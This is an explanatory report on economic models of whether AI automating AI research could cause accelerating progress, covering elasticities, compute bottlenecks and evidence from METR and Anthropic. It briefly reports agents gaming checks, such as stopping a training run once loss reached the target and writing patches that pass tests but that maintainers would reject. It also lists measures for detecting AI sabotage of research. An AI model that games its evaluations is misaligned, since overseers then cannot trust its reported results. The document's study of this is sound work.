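In this example, 1 per cent more efficiency raises the yearly increase in *A* by 0.4 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.4. Progress with a fixed staff would accelerate only if the elasticity were above 1, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms estimate that the elasticity is below 1, as in older industries.

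### What changes when AI helps with research

The next version of the model adds capability, which depends on efficiency and training compute, and lets more capable AI speed up the search for better algorithms. Efficiency now affects its own growth both directly and through capability. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each route and add the results to get the total elasticity:

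total elasticity = direct effect of efficiency + (research's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency)

If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with staff and compute held constant. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 as before, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress slows down. If a 1 per cent gain in capability instead speeds up discovery by 1.6 per cent, the total is 0.4 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.2, and progress accelerates.

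With a constant total elasticity *e*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *e*) times as long as the one before. At 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and at 1.2 it takes 13 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

| Total elasticity | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | First twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
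| 0.8 | 42 months | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At an elasticity of 1.2, an infinite series of doublings would take a finite time, about 7.7 times as long as the first doubling, or 7.7 years here. Nothing physical can improve without limit, so the elasticity must eventually fall below 1. Forethought argues that the limit could be far above the first AI systems able to do all AI research, since there is no particular reason to expect it to be close to human ability.

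A total elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of very fast progress. Forethought considers a case in which AI takes over all the research and immediately cuts the doubling time to one month. Even if each doubling then took 35 per cent longer than the last, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. So even if Good's argument is wrong about an explosion, his machines could still have enormous effects.

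### The three factors

The total elasticity is hard to measure directly, partly because people, experiments and AI systems all contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as one quantity, research effort, and assume that it produces discoveries in the same way whichever input it comes from. This lets them use data from human research to predict what AI research would do. Progress accelerates if:

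return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1

The return to research is λ/β in Jones's notation. When progress is steady, researchers can estimate this ratio from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, without knowing λ or β separately.

In the example above, λ and β are equal, so the return to research is 1. The product of the three factors is then 0.67 in the case that fizzles and 1.33 in the case that accelerates. The product differs from the total elasticity, which is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, but the two are always on the same side of 1. Comparing published estimates requires checking which of the two each estimate refers to.

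The scale used for capability doesn't affect the product. If a new index made every gain in capability look twice as large in percentage terms, capability's response to efficiency would double, but research effort's response to capability would halve.

The hardest factor to estimate is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. One approach uses the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems. If a company divides its budget well, that share shows how much extra AI labour adds to research effort. With a share of 10 per cent, doubling AI labour would raise research effort by only about 7 per cent. The effect would grow as companies spent a larger share on AI researchers, so a feedback loop that is too weak at first could become strong enough later.

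Forethought uses a simpler condition for the time after AI has taken over all the research. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and only the return to research matters. This return is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles, and it has to be above 1 for research to speed itself up.

Better methods can also reduce the computing power needed to run finished models, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the first. More capable AI improves the software for running models, and the extra AI researchers help improve training methods. Together, the two loops can therefore take progress past the threshold when the first is too weak to do so alone.

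### Why many weak AI researchers may not be enough

In the simplest models, enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. But Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates the quantity of AI labour from what AI can do. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share *α* of them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. It is 0 if tasks can't replace each other and above 1 if they can do so easily. He assumes σ is between 0 and 1, so doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another.

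With unlimited AI labour, human researchers could concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, but those tasks would still limit the total. Research could rise to at most this many times what the human staff could do alone:

(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.61, the value he uses for his estimates, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent. If tasks couldn't replace one another at all, the limits would be only 2 and 10 times.

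AI that can do more tasks doesn't speed up research much unless there are enough chips to run it. Suppose the available chips can do nine times as much work as the human researchers. Even if AI could do every task, researchers and chips together would do at most ten times as much work as the researchers alone.

Acceleration therefore requires two returns to be above 1:

- efficiency: λη/β, where a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raises the work done per chip by η per cent
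- capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β), where the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent

The smaller of the two determines the outcome in the long run. AI never does all of the research in this model, but progress can still explode if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Acceleration therefore doesn't require full automation, and the fizzle in Forethought's example shows that full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either.

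### When revenue buys more compute

The models so far hold compute constant, but better AI usually brings in more money, and companies spend much of it on chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' fullest model, capability raises output, which pays for more compute and data. Output can mean either the revenue of one company or the income of the whole economy. The condition for acceleration becomes the sum of three parts:

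research loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

The research loop that fizzled in the earlier example had a total elasticity of 0.8. With β at 0.6, it contributes (0.8 × 0.5)/0.6, or 0.67. Suppose 1 per cent more capability brings 0.5 per cent more revenue, and 1 per cent more training compute brings 0.5 per cent more capability. Buying training compute then adds 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If 1 per cent more compute for experiments and AI researchers also speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent, buying that compute adds (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3)/0.6, or about 0.13. The total is 1.04, so progress accelerates even though none of the three parts could make it do so alone.

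The second part doesn't depend on new research. Capability could accelerate with the same algorithms if larger training runs brought in enough revenue to pay for still larger ones. The formula assumes that the compute a company adds each year rises in proportion to its revenue, but investors can fund more or less compute than that, as they have for Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this to a whole economy in which research in one industry makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this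 result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic research on advanced AI, put more weight on automating production. They conclude that this would greatly speed up growth by itself, since machines could make more machines. Automating research would bring faster growth sooner but might not be enough to cause it.

The revenue loop is probably much slower than the research loop. A company can install better software on all its machines within days, but a new data centre takes years to plan and build. Tadepalli leaves compute growth out of his model for this reason. Local opposition can slow the revenue loop further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

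### Whether a shortage of compute would stop an explosion

The most disputed case is an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought argues that this is possible because training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. The machines that trained a leading model in 2025 could probably have run hundreds of thousands of copies, and those that train the first fully automated AI researcher might run millions. The early copies might be so slow that each needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. But better software would soon reduce the compute each copy needs.

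The main objection is that AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million of them sharing the experimental compute of a thousand people might spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run begins, stop unpromising runs early, and work on things that need little compute, such as prompts and the software around a model.

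These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that a fixed stock of chips would be enough. Past progress in algorithms came while compute was growing fast, so the extra compute may have caused much of it. Forethought accounts for this by lowering its estimate of the return to research from 1–4 to 0.5–2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

Training time could also slow an explosion, since each new model can take months to train. Forethought suggests using some of the efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish training in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Developers could keep reducing the delay by making each run a little faster than the last, but that would leave less of each gain for making models more capable.

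Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, focus on how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. The table shows their formula for research effort when the two have equal weight and compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
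| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

With an elasticity below 1, extra labour soon has almost no effect. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, the only condition is that the return to research exceeds 1, as in Forethought's model. With an elasticity of exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share has to exceed β.

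One estimate of how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research uses data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If they replace each other easily, companies should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. These companies did so, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion plausible.

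The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it counts how many such experiments a company could afford. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that labour couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour can't replace experiments at all.

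Both estimates are weak. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and on some guesswork about wages and chips. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. But adding training compute to the first model's equation completely changed its result, which should not have happened if that model were right.

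The disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the models. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, better algorithms will let them run more and more of these on the same chips. If they need to test ideas near full scale, better algorithms won't let them run more experiments, because developers use the same gains to make the full-scale models more powerful. A company with enough compute for three full-scale runs could still do only three. The answer may also differ between human and AI researchers, and data from before 2025 can't show how well AI would choose its experiments.

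### What large, scale-dependent advances would change

In the models, efficiency rises smoothly, but a few advances probably produced most of the past gains in training efficiency. Kortum's search model helps show whether rare, very valuable ideas would make an explosion more likely.

Suppose AI does all the searching for ideas, the values of ideas have a Pareto tail with exponent *a*, the best idea determines efficiency, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The total elasticity is then 2 − *a*. When *a* = 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. When *a* = 1.2, it takes only 15 per cent longer, so a heavier tail helps. But progress accelerates only if *a* is below 1, which is a heavier tail than in any of Scherer and Harhoff's samples of innovations. The comparison is loose, because developers combine many ideas in one model and those samples measure profits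 instead of efficiency. Still, a few huge successes are not enough by themselves to make progress accelerate.

The biggest known advances also helped much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues' extreme formula, in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, shows what this could mean for AI research on fixed compute. If algorithmic quality *A* and training compute *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves capability at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of them. If compute then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000.

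Once *A* exceeds *T*, capability no longer responds to efficiency. This makes the product of the three factors zero, so the research loop stops. How far the loop gets depends on how far *A* is below *T* when AI takes over the research. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10,000 at that point, the algorithms could still improve a hundredfold before compute became the limit.

However, the revenue loop would become stronger. Beyond that point, 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by about 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, because better algorithms that need the extra compute already exist. If most advances were like this, AI would mainly make buying chips more profitable, and progress would depend on how fast companies could build data centres.

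Cunningham and colleagues also give a reply to this argument. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because growing compute made those algorithms worth looking for. They had little reason to look for methods whose benefits would appear only with far more compute than anyone had, and they couldn't have tested such methods anyway. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as many academic researchers already do. We could then infer little from the past record about what they could find.

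This reply shows that progress on fixed compute could continue, but not that it would be fast. Forethought points out that every increase in compute may have given researchers a new set of easy ideas to find. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep looking for methods that work at the same scale, and returns might diminish much faster than in the past. The shrinking gains in the NanoGPT speedrun may be an example.

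### Temporary spurts

Progress can accelerate for a while and then slow down, because the elasticities change. This is especially likely if AI is better at some parts of the work than at others. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total cost from $100 million to $55 million, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to $50.5 million, and no further progress on that step can bring it below $50 million. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the acceleration then ends unless AI starts to improve the first step too.

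A spurt can also end because a method is close to its natural limit. If a program already uses a chip's full computing power half the time, researchers can at most double its speed. Other methods have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

AI should help most where results can be checked automatically with little compute. It is easy to measure whether a change makes a model run faster, but finding out whether a new network design is better may require a large training run. In an "apple-picking" model by Cunningham and Shetty, AI can find all the improvements up to a certain level of difficulty. It finds those quickly, and further progress then depends on people or on a more capable AI.

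A few months of accelerating progress would therefore not prove that an explosion had begun. Stronger evidence would be AI continuing to speed up the parts of research that were holding back the rest.

### Narrow and broad capability

The research loop depends on AI being good at AI research, which may not be the same as being good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate a narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from a broad capability, which determines economic output but doesn't feed back into research. Gains in training efficiency could then accelerate while AI improved at most other jobs no faster than before.

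For broad capability to accelerate as well, efficiency gains must keep improving it. Suppose the total elasticity of the research loop is 1.2, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.3 per cent. The value for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so efficiency accelerates while the growth of broad capability slows. This might happen if AI lacked good training data for practical work but could practise improving algorithms without such data.

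A narrow acceleration could still affect fields well beyond AI research. Computers can also check results in mathematics, games and much of programming, so AI might solve long-standing problems in those fields while improving slowly at less clearly defined work. The economic effects would be uneven, and if customers mainly wanted help with the less clearly defined work, revenue would not rise fast enough to pay for much more compute.

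An AI looking only for better benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Cunningham and colleagues think such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

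## How strong is the research loop now?

AI already speeds up parts of AI research, but by the best available estimate, the research loop is only a little over half as strong as it would need to be to keep accelerating by itself. The estimate is rough because its most important input is what researchers at one company say about their own productivity.

### A threshold of 15 per cent per ECI point

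In Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, three factors have to multiply to more than 1. They set the return to research at 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. For capability's response to efficiency, they use the slope of 6.5 ECI points per log unit of training compute. That leaves research effort's response to capability, which nobody has measured, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

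1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this with what AI seems to have done so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at:

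ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

That is about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, the gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster than it would be without AI. At 9 per cent per point, the three factors multiply to 0.56. If the product stayed at that level, every 1 per cent of efficiency a company gained from extra staff or chips would eventually bring another 0.56 per cent through AI's help with research, then 0.56 times that, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. Progress would still slow down if staff and compute stopped growing.

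### How far off the calculation could be

The return to research and the slope are easier to check together. Multiplying the slope by the growth rate of efficiency gives the number of ECI points that better methods add each year. The threshold is the growth rate of research effort divided by that number. Cunningham and colleagues' inputs imply 7.1 points a year, but other ways of dividing the observed rise of about 15 points between compute and methods give anything from about 5 to 9:

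| Points a year from better methods | Threshold if research effort doubles every year | If it triples | If it grows 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 13% | 21% | 29% |
| 7.1 | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| 9.0 | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| 15 (the whole rise) | 5% | 7% | 10% |

If research effort really triples every year, a gain of 9 per cent per point is enough only if better methods account for nearly 13 of the 15 points. The gain comes much closer to being enough if effort only doubles.

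The evidence on research effort is thin. Total staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, but both figures include more than research. Growth in research effort may have sped up recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months, which means it must have started below 1 per cent. If AI researchers took 5 per cent of a company's research budget and their number grew as fast as that share, research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Cunningham and colleagues left this surge out because their figure for efficiency growth predates it.

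Scale-dependent innovations would also raise the threshold, because with compute fixed they would add less than 6.5 points per log unit of efficiency.

The NanoGPT speedrun suggests the threshold could be lower. METR found that a 1 per cent improvement took people about as much work when the record was 3 minutes as when it was 1.5 minutes. If ideas in AI generally got harder to find this slowly, the return to research would be far above 1. But METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of how long people worked are very uncertain.

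The fourfold speed-up is the weakest input. It is probably too high, for two reasons:

- People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic itself thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower. With a twofold gain, the figure falls to about 4 per cent per point.
- Faster researchers are only one part of research effort, because experiments also need compute. If staff account for a third of the cost, making them four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

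However, the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and AI's usefulness has probably grown faster in the later ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. The speed-up and the points also match only roughly, because the staff were rating Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

Another way to estimate the missing factor is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by γ, which measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Epoch AI's 2023 work implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so a model one point better is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If γ is 0.3, just over half of the research budget would have to go on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget would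 not quite be enough.

Even a gain of 9 per cent per point would imply that AI researchers already account for 29 to 58 per cent of the budget. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. So either the staff overestimated their gain, or γ is out of date, or Anthropic spends much less on AI researchers than would be worthwhile.

In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Under that calibration, such an acceleration could have started already only if AI's help has grown much faster in the latest models than on average, or if research effort has grown much more slowly than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

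### What independent tests have found

METR's 2025 randomised trial, still the best-known experiment on AI and programmers, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it supports the assumption that AI gave researchers little help when Claude Code came out. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over 16 ECI points, that would be a productivity gain of 2 to 4 per cent per point, though the workers and models differ from those at Anthropic.

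Automated tests can also make AI's work look better than it is. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. All the changes passed the benchmark's tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

In July 2026, METR tried to compare an agent with human researchers more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun. It calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

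To estimate how much human work the improvements took, METR interviewed two contributors who held 25 of the contest's 82 records. They recalled spending an average of 24 hours on each of six records, which together brought a 9.8 per cent improvement. Most of their time went on ideas that failed. METR combined this with estimates from an AI judge that read each code change, and concluded that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

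Six AI models then worked alone from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. METR spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days, including the cost of chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two strongest did as follows:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
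|---|---|---|
| Improvement after repeated measurements | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of it that the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if 1% costs people $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if 1% costs people $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

For comparison, METR estimates that all human work on the contest was worth about $250,000. The exact horizons mean little because they depend so much on what a human improvement costs. The size of the improvements is more informative. One or two ordinary human contributions would have achieved as much.

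The agents mostly adjusted settings, which the maintainer described as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. He was more impressed when it found from its training logs that loading data was slow and rewrote that part of the program. Some of the other gains were close to cheating, such as stopping a run as soon as its loss reached the target.

The agents might have done better under other conditions. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and many were probably wasteful, although METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have increased the total improvement much. The 78th record already included some changes made by AI, so there may have been fewer improvements left that the agents could find. But developers don't disclose whether they train their models on this contest, and such training would make the agents look better than they are. METR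 tested agents working alone, so its results don't measure how much agents help a human researcher.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's own figures suggest a much larger effect. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

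More code doesn't bring a proportional increase in research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), presents a model in which AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

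Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have paid people to do. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but valuing them at four years of an engineer's pay would exaggerate what Anthropic gained.

Anthropic tests every new model by asking it to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The task resembles the NanoGPT speedrun, where the best agent gained 1.5 per cent. The results probably differ mainly because Anthropic's program leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas people had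 already set dozens of records in the speedrun. A leading company's training software is probably more like the speedrun in this respect.

Choosing what to do next is a harder test of research ability. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher was about to go off course, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. On 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are improving, but the first set included only moments when the researchers chose badly, so it doesn't show that the models have better judgement than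 the researchers.

In Anthropic's most ambitious example, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, which is a serious limitation if agents are to improve the next generation.

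Data on overall progress don't yet show a clear effect of AI's help. Anthropic points out that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. But the ECI began to rise faster in April 2024, ten months before Claude Code came out, so coding agents can't have started the faster trend, though they may have helped sustain it. Any recent effect would also take time to appear, because researchers first have to turn better methods into a finished model.

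### Agents as apple-pickers

Agents can beat people on a small budget and lose to them on a large one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. An agent picks faster for the same money, but can reach only the fraction λ that hang low enough. If people and agents spend *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ, and find apples at rates *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ, the fraction left on the tree is:

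λ*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose people would find 63 per cent of all improvements for $10,000. An agent finds improvements within its reach ten times as fast per dollar, but can reach only 30 per cent of them:

| Budget | Found by an agent alone | Found by people alone |
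|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,430 | 29% | 29% |
| $6,860 | 30% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is $3,430. Running the agent for twice as long adds almost nothing, so two agents are worth less than two people. The best plan is to spend the first $1,350 on the agent and the rest on people.

After the switch, people find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per dollar as they would have without the agent. The agent therefore gives research a one-time gain but doesn't speed it up afterward. Cunningham and Shetty estimated very loosely that in March 2026 this gain was equal to between a week and a month of professional work. A new model that can get further would add another gain, and frequent releases could make progress look smooth.

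Research sustains itself in this model only if each generation of agents reaches enough new apples to improve the next generation by more than the previous one improved it. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements researchers have left. The model omits the help AI gives human researchers, the compute experiments need, and the possibility that a discovery by people puts new improvements within an agent's reach. It is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that a company could multiply an agent's early gains by running thousands of copies.

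### Small improvements and large advances

Cunningham and Shetty collected examples of agents improving on well-studied methods:

| System | What it improved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) | A part of the software that trains Gemini | 23% faster |
| AlphaEvolve | How Google schedules work on its computers | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| TTT-Discover (January 2026) | A calculation used in AlphaFold | Over 15% better than the best human version |
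| Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (March 2026) | Training a small language model | About 11%, from some 20 of 700 changes tried |
| Two AI-assisted entries in the NanoGPT speedrun | Training a small language model | About 1.2% and 0.9% |

These are real gains, and 0.7 per cent of Google's computers is worth a lot of money. But most came from searching through settings or rewriting code to use chips better. Karpathy said his agent's changes were not ground-breaking research "(yet)". By contrast, human researchers came up with Muon, the optimiser that has spread from the speedrun to far larger models.

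None of the examples resembles the Transformer or Chinchilla's rule, whose benefits grew with compute. This is weak evidence that agents can't make such advances, because large advances are rare. The Transformer and Chinchilla's rule came five years apart, and agents have been doing this kind of work for only a year or two. Most of the tests also use small models and quick experiments, where it would be hard to recognise an advance whose benefits grow with scale.

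Anthropic argues that AI may not need such ideas, because breakthroughs arrive years apart and most progress between them is incremental. That probably describes how researchers spend their time, but it fits poorly with the MIT experiments, in which two advances accounted for 88 per cent of the explained gain in training efficiency up to 2023. If the same pattern holds, agents that make only small improvements would speed up most of the work but a much smaller share of the progress.

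Agents could still help with large advances indirectly, by writing the code and watching the runs when researchers test a new design at many sizes. Chinchilla's rule came from such careful measurement, which agents might do well if they had enough compute. But Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to contribute less to pre-training than to work that gives quick results, such as improving the software around a finished model.

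### What companies could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements of how far AI is taking over AI research. Ten of them bear on the strength of the research loop:

| Measurement | What it could show |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Which parts of research AI might take over |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and both together | Whether people still add anything |
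| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Whether methods are improving faster |
| Regular staff surveys | Where researchers think AI helps most |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as which research to fund | Whether AI is moving beyond routine work |
| How researchers divide their time | Which tasks people have stopped doing |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing staff or widening the gap between them |
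| Division of compute between activities | How much goes on AI researchers |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | How independently it works |

The other four concern oversight: how often company checks catch deliberate sabotage by an AI, how models behave in tests of misconduct, how many defects the work AI produces contains, and how often AI systems have actually tried to subvert research.

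No single measurement would show how strong the loop is. Compute could take a growing share of research spending simply because training runs are getting larger, and a company might hire more researchers because AI has made each one more productive. Data on how companies divide their compute would fill the largest gap in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, since they found no public figures for how much companies spend on running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report this division to governments in confidence, and that governments could then publish industry totals.

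Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial inside a company that tests how much a more capable model raises productivity, which would measure the missing factor more directly. The company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare what they discover over several months. If the two models were ten ECI points apart, the 15 per cent threshold would correspond to the teams with the newest model achieving nearly five times as much research as the others.
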